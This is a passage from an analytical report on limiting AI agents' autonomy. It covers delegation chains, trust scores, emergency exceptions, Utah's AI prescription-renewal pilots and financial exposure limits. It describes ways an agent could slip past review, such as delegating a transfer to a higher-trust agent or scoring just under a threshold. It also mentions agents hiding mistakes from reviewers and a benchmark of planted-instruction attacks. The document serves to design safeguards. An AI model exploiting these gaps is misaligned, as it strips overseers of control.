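That limit has to be a cumulative budget to catch split payments. A budget that resets at midnight lets the agent move $20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later, so the program above counts all transfers in the last 24 hours. The software should also deduct each transfer from the budget when it authorises the payment. If it waits for the bank to complete the payment, it could approve two $15,000 requests that arrive together, because the full $20,000 would still be available when it checked each one.

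The budget must also cover every agent that has access to the same money. Five agents with separate limits of $20,000 each could together move $100,000.

### Tasks passed to a second agent

Suppose the office agent needs approval for transfers, but a specialised payments agent has earned level 2. If the office agent could ask the payments agent to make a transfer, the transfer would avoid prior review. In AWS's design, the lowest level in the chain applies, so a person must still approve the transfer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs.

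*KYA* (2026) instead adds points to an agent's risk score when it delegates to a high-risk agent. In its lender example, 8 extra points raise the score of the agent that sorts loan applications to 61, just above the 60 at which closer review begins. But an agent that started at 45 could delegate to the same high-risk agent and still avoid closer review, because its score would reach only 53.

Holding a chain of agents to the lowest level among them can be too strict. An agent that looks up exchange rates has no permission to move money, so counting it as part of the chain would block every transfer that uses its figures. The rule should cover agents that request or pass on an action, but not those that only supply information. Bad information can still cause a bad payment, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao check where the recipient's details came from.

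### Rules that conflict

When two domains cap an AI system's autonomy, the lower cap satisfies both. If a customer returns a prescription inhaler, the refund rules may allow a person to review the refund afterward while the pharmacy's rules require review beforehand, so a person approves the refund first. This works only if both domains measure autonomy on the same scale. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that domains have no shared vocabulary for comparing autonomy, and they propose a common range from full human command to full autonomy.

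Combining rules is harder when one requires an action that another forbids. Suppose a contract promises refunds within 24 hours, but a fraud rule holds payments to new accounts for three days. Holding the refund would break the contract, so the strictest rule is no longer automatically the safest. The company could decide in advance which rule has priority. If it hasn't, XACML's *only-one-applicable* algorithm returns Indeterminate when two policies cover the same request, and the software can then ask a person. The *first-applicable* algorithm would instead apply whichever rule happened to be listed first.

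### Model updates and old approvals

After a model update, the clinic's cap stays the same, but the agent's earned level may no longer be justified. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach to each permission a list of acceptable changes. A correction to the agent's instructions might be on the list, while a new language model might not. Any change outside the list suspends the permission before the next action, even if that action is within the cap.

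The list is a compromise. If permission applied only to an exact copy of the agent, every harmless change would cancel it. If the software checked only for new tools, it would miss a new model or a change in the task, such as when a programming agent moves from testing code to releasing it.

Actions that have been approved but not yet carried out need a separate check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a trading agent whose order was approved under version 41 of its permissions. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. The software compares the version numbers and rejects the order. Permissions can shrink even if the agent hasn't changed, for instance when a market crash makes tests from calmer conditions irrelevant.

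### Emergencies

Under the program above, a patient who runs out of heart tablets on Saturday night would have to wait until Monday if no clinician is available sooner, even if waiting is more dangerous than renewing the prescription without review. If missing two days of tablets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm and an unreviewed renewal has a 1 in 10,000 chance, waiting is ten times as dangerous.

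The clinic could write a narrow exception in advance, which might let the agent issue three days' supply of the same drug at the same dose, once, and require it to alert the pharmacist on call. Something other than the agent, such as a dispensing record showing that the last supply has run out, should confirm that the conditions hold. Otherwise anyone could lift the cap by writing "urgent" in an email.

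The clinic also has to write the exception into the original rule, so that the rule denies unreviewed renewals except in a confirmed emergency. Under deny-overrides, a separate rule permitting emergency renewals would have no effect, because the original rule's Deny would still override it.

A permission system can itself cause emergencies. NIST warns that a whole organisation could stop functioning if nobody can reach the software that decides on requests. AWS provides an emergency stop that blocks every use of a tool, usually within seconds. That would be useful if the agent began issuing thousands of false refunds, but a clinic that used it would need staff ready to take over the renewals.

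### Failures that should count everywhere

Some failures, such as hiding a mistake from a reviewer, should affect every domain. After such a failure, the company can set `agent_ceiling` to 1 so that a person approves everything the agent does. Nobody has to rewrite the clinic's or the adviser's rules.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao get a similar effect by giving each agent a single trust score that falls quickly and recovers slowly. An agent starts at 0.8. Each suspicious event cuts its score by 30 percent, and each normal action closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. One suspicious event lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions to return to 0.8, the score the sample rule requires for payments. Three in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.274, and the software withdraws all the agent's permissions. However, refused requests count as suspicious, so a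 badly written rule could ruin the score of an agent that has done nothing wrong.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* would cancel permissions along a whole chain of agents if one agent's reputation dropped suddenly. But a slow decline can be just as serious. Shihab and colleagues tested a policy that lowers an agent's level only if its score falls by more than 0.10 in one step. In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, agents kept more authority than their scores supported for an average of 0.8 of 20 steps. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, they kept too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 steps. A policy that waited for three low scores in a row reduced this to about 10 steps. A demotion rule should therefore consider how low the score is as well as how fast it fell.

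Failures can also spread between agents that use each other's work. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) block every agent that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that has failed a test. In their simulation of 17 agents at a financial firm, the trading agent's failure blocked 6 others and left 10 working. They decided against blocking agents whose risk scores passed a threshold, because that would have shut down some high-risk agents that had no fault, and the choice of penalty points would have determined which others stopped.

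### Overrides in published designs

Several of the recent designs for AI agents contain no true override.

| Design | Limit that earned trust can't lift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | None | 100 simulated runs |
| AWS | None at the top tier | No published results |
| Weber and Taneja | None, though a person authorises each promotion | Small pilot of output quality |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Block after a failure upstream | Simulation of 17 agents |
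| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Every condition other than trust | Two benchmarks of attacks on agents |
| Zhang and Zhang | Fixed ceiling | Mathematical proof |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Ceiling set by the responsible person or organisation | Scenarios with a simulated broker |
| Zheng and colleagues | Level set by the company's risk assessment | Two systems in use, with no comparison |

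AWS's agents start with permission only to read and list data, and can progress to full access, with their actions checked only afterwards. AWS scores them on their last 50 actions. By the rule of three, even 50 perfect actions show only that the error rate is probably below 6 percent, which is thousands of times the clinic's threshold for renewals. The design would be easy to fix, because in its policy language one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The clinic could permanently prohibit renewals without approval, and promotion would then no longer remove the need for approval.

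*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also relaxes approval requirements as performance improves. It keeps monitoring and audits in place at every stage but sets no fixed cap for high-stakes domains. The paper illustrates the framework with an email agent but does not test it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also score each agent by multiplying its potential impact, from 1 to 10, by its degree of autonomy, from 1 to 5, and adding points for risky tools:

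risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

The trading agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, so its risk is 35.2. That puts it in the top tier, which requires tests against attacks and at least 500 samples of its reasoning. If a person approved every trade, autonomy would fall to 1 and risk to 11.2, with impact unchanged. The agent would then be in the lowest tier, which requires only checks on its outputs. Like the controllability rating for cars, the score therefore assumes that human intervention works. It determines how much testing an agent needs but doesn't limit what the agent may do.

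The strongest test results are for *AGENTCAP*. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran agents through about 2,000 cases in which attackers had planted instructions in the material the agents read. With their software in place, none of the attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, and agents under attack completed almost as many of their real tasks as before. This is good evidence that a veto outside the model can stop forbidden actions. But the researchers wrote rules to suit the benchmarks' tools and tasks, and a clinic's rules might have gaps. The tests also don't measure how often an agent follows every rule and still makes a mistake that no attacker caused.

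Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if the monitoring software detects every action, assesses its effects correctly and is beyond the agent's control. These conditions are hard to meet, and the proof doesn't establish where a clinic should set the ceiling. The trading scenarios show that software can apply a ceiling and reject outdated orders, though only in one simulated domain.

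Zheng and colleagues describe AI systems in ordinary use at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but the company requires supervision because a faulty repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company might let it carry out some reversible tasks as checks improve, so even this limit can change with better evidence.

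## Medicine: staged permission and acts reserved to clinicians

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company's product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. One of the office's agreements is with Doctronic, which runs a chatbot that discusses people's symptoms and sells video visits with doctors. In January 2026 Doctronic's AI system began handling prescription renewal requests in Utah, under supervision that is meant to loosen in stages.

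### Starting under full review

Doctronic already had a long track record when it applied. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites more than 14 million chats since 2023 and a study of 500 urgent-care visits by phone or video. In that study, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 cases (99.2 percent). Its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent, so different diagnoses must often have led to similar plans. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

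The record may have helped Doctronic get into the programme, but it did not shorten the test. The agreement, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, has three phases:

- *Phase one*: for the first 250 patients, a physician with a Utah licence reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase two*: for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone out.
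- *Phase three*: physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 percent of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

Starting under full review was reasonable because urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, such as a sore throat, while a renewal depends on what has changed since a doctor chose the drug. The patient's kidneys may have weakened, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. Counting urgent-care visits as evidence about renewals would be trust transfer, even though both are medicine.

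The agreement fixes the length of the test but leaves the office to decide what counts as passing. It lists things to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but sets no required figure for any of them.

Phase three's monthly sample can show that performance has dropped sharply, but it would provide little protection for any one patient. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous mistake among them, physicians who reviewed 10 percent would come across such a mistake about once every ten months. At 5 percent, they would come across one about every twenty months.

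### The drug list and the exits to a doctor

The system may renew only the roughly 190 drugs on a closed list. The list includes amlodipine for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and apixaban, a blood thinner. A closed list has an advantage over a list of banned drugs, because the system can't renew a newly approved drug until somebody adds it.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is only partial, since the memo also calls for current laboratory results on file before the system renews apixaban and two similar drugs.

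The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician in person or remotely. This requirement limits how long an unsuitable prescription can continue before a clinician sees the patient, and nothing in the agreement relaxes it for a system with a good record.

For each request, the patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is still working. It must pass the case to a physician if:

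- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the information conflicts, or the case is too complex or falls outside clinical guidelines;
- the patient may have a complication related to the drug;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

The first and last of these rely on something other than the system's own judgement. The others have the same weakness as asking the office agent to recognise medical questions for itself.

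### 250 patients or 250 per drug group

Accounts of the pilot differ on how long phase one lasts. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) said in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Under the signed agreement, they would review prescriptions for the first 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule, and each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once the pharmacy has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move.

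The change closed a gap in the original rule, under which the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners without prior review after handling 250 patients who mostly took blood-pressure tablets. The drug list sorts medicines into classes such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If nine such groups had to qualify separately, phase one would require 2,250 prescriptions.

But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, so each case provides slightly weaker evidence. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Three renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than renewals for three patients, because a mistake about that one patient's medical history could affect all three renewals.

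### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's second agreement does set numbers. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April that the state had authorised Legion Health's system to renew prescriptions for a limited set of psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. The system may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

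According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the system more than 98 percent of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree more than 99 percent of the time. Random monthly checks follow.

The first pass mark allows 4 disagreements in 250, since 5 would mean exactly 98 percent agreement. A system with 4 disagreements could still have a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence used earlier. A system with a true rate of 3 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of passing, compared with 89 percent for one with a true rate of 1 percent. The second pass mark allows 9 disagreements in 1,000, which lowers the upper bound on the true rate to about 1.6 percent. The two tests are therefore fairly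 good at identifying a system that physicians often overrule.

The 1,250 renewals are too few to show that harm is rare. Even if all of them were harmless, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.24 percent on the rate of harm, about 190 times the clinic's threshold of 1.25 in 100,000.

Agreement is also different from safety, because many disagreements would do no harm, as when a physician asks for a blood test that would have come back normal. Suppose 1 disagreement in 100 would have led to an injury. A system with a 2 percent disagreement rate, which would come close to passing under the state's rules, would then injure 2 patients in 10,000 if nobody reviewed its renewals. That is 16 times the clinic's threshold.

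Agreement can hide harm as well. If the physician sees only what the system has collected, and the system never asked about a new rash, both may approve a drug that is causing an allergic reaction. The state could test for this by having a few patients also speak to a physician who hasn't seen the system's notes. A company can also raise its agreement rate by sending every difficult case to a person. That isn't dangerous in itself, but the rate then covers only the cases the system kept.

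### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those, which raised the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate to 97 percent.

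For every 100 requests, the system recommended 72 renewals and 28 referrals. The first physician approved about 66 of the renewals, the second approved about 4 more, and both had doubts about the remaining 2. Physicians thought 19 of the referrals were right and 9 were too cautious.

The 97 percent figure favors the system because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, and might have objected to some that the first approved. Suppose two physicians each had an independent 9 percent chance of questioning any renewal. Both would question it less than 1 percent of the time, but at least one would do so 17 percent of the time. The same opinions could therefore produce an agreement rate of 99 percent if one approval settles the case, or 83 percent if one objection does.

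Doctronic's own physicians did the review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so we can't put an upper bound on the error rate, though we can for Legion's test. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation.

*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging for Doctronic, but it raises a problem for Legion's pass mark. If two physicians agree on only about 91 percent of renewals, most physicians would fail a test that requires more than 98 percent. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut, or Legion may count agreement only after a second review. The pass mark is hard to interpret without a definition of agreement.

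After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic also rated the cases in which physicians disagreed with its system, and put all of the reported ones between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are better evidence about harm than the agreement rate, although they come from the company. The lack of incidents shows little about how safe the system would be on its own, because a physician had to approve every renewal. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

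Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians thought many of its referrals were too cautious. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the earlier results may not apply to the retuned system. The office appears to recognize this risk. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it welcomed the system's caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

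### The medical board asks for a suspension

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, in which they complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They called overseeing prescription renewals "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". The board argued that each renewal requires somebody to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that without this review a patient could spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them.

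The board claimed that renewal is a reserved act, but its reasons are about mistakes and would equally support a risk threshold. If a system reassessed patients as reliably as physicians do, its patients would be no more likely to stay on outdated treatment. To show that no amount of evidence should be enough to let a system handle renewals, the board would have needed a different kind of argument, such as that patients are entitled to a decision by someone who can lose a licence over it.

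The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer about phase one, but the board's main worry was phase two, when the system starts authorising renewals without a physician. For that phase, the state could promise only that the system would first have to be shown to be safe, and it didn't say how safe. The board is advisory and couldn't stop the pilot itself. It and the office have since set up a joint working group.

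Two weeks later, the office responded to a more specific criticism, that the system doesn't have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has been prescribed but doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure or a new diagnosis. The office replied in a memo that many ordinary renewals are based on no more information than that. Covering doctors often work through queues of requests without looking closely at each one, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of an uncontrolled drug without a doctor's authorisation.

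The memo also acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine one. A full record matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers. Even so, the office decided against requiring records, partly because about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a requirement could exclude many of them. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note the reasons of those who decline.

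Much of this dispute is about what to compare the system with. It has less information than a careful physician with the full record, but it may well do better than a hurried physician with a long queue, and some patients would otherwise go without their medicine. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Slow renewals could explain only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and he includes people who can't afford the drug.

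The board's criticism led to tighter rules for some medicines. The state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent blood clots, the memo proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a first supply of no more than 30 days, a physician's visit at about 90 days and another review every six months. It also proposed that the system never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Separate limits for each drug fit the risks better than one agreement rate for all 190 drugs.

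### Liability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum*. As TechTarget reports, she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if its system's mistakes injured patients. The contract leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited any claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or insure themselves.

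A company that pays $200 for a serious injury also has a reason to end review too early, just as the clinic that bore only a tenth of the loss did.

Every prescription in the pilots carries a human physician's name, and the office says that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't quite fit that description, because in it the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals, provided that the physician has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers. An injured patient could still go to court, but when nobody has reviewed a renewal, the physician's name on it protects the patient less than it appears to.

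Mello's other concern was scope creep, where a company changes or extends an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, including some injectables that it left out for safety. So far the state has taken drugs off the list and required a separate agreement for each new company. But the pressure to expand is strong, since the slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals. Mello is on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare, according to the same slides.

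### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah went further in October 2026 by approving three pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One lets Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions for acne. The state's earlier agreements did not allow an AI system to issue first prescriptions for any condition.

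Nolla's system works from photographs of the face and structured questions. It can choose only among creams and gels that the state has approved in advance, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and it may not prescribe tablets. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The state calls these refusals hard stops, and they follow fixed rules.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's prescriptions daily for the next 500, and then checks a sample every week. The state describes such pilots somewhat differently. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and physicians can switch to weekly reviews only after at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard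 stops over hundreds of cases.

The pass mark is lower for starting a treatment than for Legion's renewals, even though the state says that starting one carries more responsibility. This is probably because an acne cream can do less damage than a mistake with a psychiatric drug. Later review is also more useful for the cream, because a physician who spots a bad choice the next day can tell the patient to stop using it. The evidence is still thin, because with 5 disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate could be about 10 percent.

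| Company | What its system does | Condition for ending full prior review | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common drugs | 250 prescriptions in each drug group, plus the office's approval | Phase one after seven months |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Over 98 percent agreement on 250 requests | Authorised by April 2026, starting under prior review |
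| Nolla Health | Prescribes and renews acne creams and gels | At least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops | Launched in September 2026, starting under prior review |
| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions | Benchmarks in its agreement | Not begun in early October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic floor therapy for women | Benchmarks in its agreement | Not begun in early October 2026 |

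The state can also take permission away. In pilots like Nolla's, a severe injury or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's original term ran only until October 2026, and continuing after that required a new decision. No pilot can last more than three years, even with both possible extensions.

Utah's limits under these rules are risk thresholds, including some that look like acts reserved to clinicians. In April the state assured the medical board that Doctronic's system could not start a new prescription, but by autumn it had allowed another system to do so for one mild condition. Every pilot still excludes controlled substances, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that "nothing is excluded forever" and that riskier uses need more evidence.

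The state has not decided what should replace the pilots. One option it has put to the board is a licence for AI systems, in which federal regulators would evaluate a system's training and the state would then monitor its "digital residency". Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework with common standards. A licence for an AI system would have to be much narrower than a doctor's. A medical licence covers a very wide range of work because people who pass the exams and finish their training can usually handle related tasks too, but AI systems are less consistent from one task to the next.

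### What the FDA requires of autonomous diagnosis

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device, whether it needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe. Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed to prescribe the drug, and putting a physician's name on every prescription may formally satisfy that rule. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme, but a decision not to intervene doesn't settle whether the programme complies with federal law.

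The FDA has allowed AI systems to make medical decisions without a clinician. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs.

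Under targets fixed before the trial, the software had to detect more than 85 percent of people with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. It detected 173 of 198 (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of 621 (89.5 percent). Fixing the targets first prevented the developer from choosing a pass mark to fit its results. The trial was quite small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 82 percent.

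The trial also checked the software's answers against good evidence of whether the disease was there, which is a better measure than agreement. An independent reading centre provided that evidence by grading more detailed images of the same eyes. Utah's reviewers mostly judge whether a renewal looks reasonable from the information the system has gathered. Renewals have no equally clear right answer, but the state could at least follow patients for some months and record who became ill or had to change drugs.

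IDx-DR met the risk threshold for working alone with evidence from its own domain, even though it missed 25 of 198 cases of diabetic retinopathy, or about 1 in 8. The threshold made sense because many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and because retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for a later test to catch it. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only images from one kind of camera. A good record there would not have let the software look for a different eye disease.

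The FDA still authorises devices for a stated use, but it has made updates easier. Under a law from December 2022, a company can describe its planned changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This is a sensible way to handle the problem that one model's record doesn't carry over to the next, at least for foreseeable changes. Such a plan would be harder to write for replacing the whole language model behind a system like Doctronic's.

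Some medical software doesn't need the FDA's permission. Since 2016, federal law has not treated certain programs as devices if they advise health professionals who can check the reasons for the advice themselves. The FDA loosened its reading of this exemption in January 2026, but the exemption doesn't cover programs that advise patients directly. The same medical reasoning could therefore require authorisation when it goes to a patient but not when it goes to a doctor. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, adding a human approver doesn't change a system's risk class. The American rule is reasonable only if doctors check the advice, and trials of doctors working with AI give some reason to doubt that they do.

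### Acts that the law keeps for clinicians

California and Illinois have gone beyond thresholds by reserving some acts to clinicians. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue can make that decision.

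The ban reserves to clinicians only the decisions that go against the patient. Software can still sort requests, and the ban does not mention approvals. The difference makes sense because the insurer pays for a wrong approval, whereas a wrong denial saves it money and leaves the patient without treatment. If insurers could automate denials by meeting an error threshold, they would have a reason to argue for a lenient one and to count errors in their own favour.

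Illinois passed a law limiting the use of AI in therapy in August 2025. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for some support tasks such as keeping notes. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. It may draft a treatment plan, but a licensed professional has to review and approve it. Fines run up to $10,000 for each violation.

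The Illinois law therefore combines two kinds of limit. Therapeutic conversation is a reserved act, which AI may not conduct even with a professional's approval. Treatment plans have an autonomy cap at prior review, meaning that AI can do most of the work but a person must approve the result. Neither limit has an exception for systems with good results, so a company with strong trial evidence would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. By contrast, Utah's law on mental health chatbots, from the same year, allows them but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information.

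Reserving an act to clinicians avoids the statistical problems of the Utah pilots, since nobody has to decide how many cases are enough or what counts as agreement. But if AI systems become good enough to perform the act safely, a permanent rule would still keep patients from using them. Utah says that up to 500,000 of its residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and for some of them the alternative to an AI system is no treatment.

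Such a law also needs to define the restricted act clearly. Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The law plainly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist. It is less clear how it applies when somebody tells a general chatbot about their depression every night and neither the company nor the user calls it therapy.

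## Finance: limits on loss and the tiering of models

A stockbroker can cap a trading program's losses without knowing how good the program is, because software can add up the money at stake before each order goes out. Exposure limits are therefore common in finance, and the law required them years before anyone let a language model trade. In medicine, by contrast, Utah relies on physicians' opinions to tell whether an AI system renewed a prescription correctly.

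A long record is a poor substitute for such a limit. Suppose a trading program has run for ten years, or about 2,520 trading days, without a disastrous loss. If the days are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 disastrous day in 840, so the rate could still be as high as about one every three years and four months. That is too high for a firm that one such day would bankrupt. Markets also have long quiet spells, so ten good years may include few of the conditions in which the program would fail.

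### Checks before an order goes out

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. The broker's system must reject any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size, or their duplication of earlier orders. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a hedge fund can't have them removed by pointing to its results.

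The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, often called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee restarts it. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

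Suppose a broker gives a customer $50 million of credit and rejects any order for more than 10,000 shares or priced more than 5 percent away from the last trade. If the customer's program tries to buy 1,000,000 shares instead of 1,000, the size check stops it. If it offers $150 for a share that last traded at $100, the price check stops it. If it sends 600 ordinary-looking orders of $100,000 each, each passes both checks, but the credit limit stops the program after 500. Like any cumulative budget, the credit limit has to count orders when they go out.

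Neither rule sets the level of the limits. The EU rule requires firms to consider their experience, including how long they have traded by algorithm, when they set their market and credit limits. A good record can therefore help justify a higher limit, but a firm must always have one.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent many of its orders through an automated router, which split them into smaller pieces and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm explains how the router lost more than $460 million in one morning.

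The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had already traded. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Before trading began on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it never registered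 that it had finished.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the fault ran. A few days later, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors.

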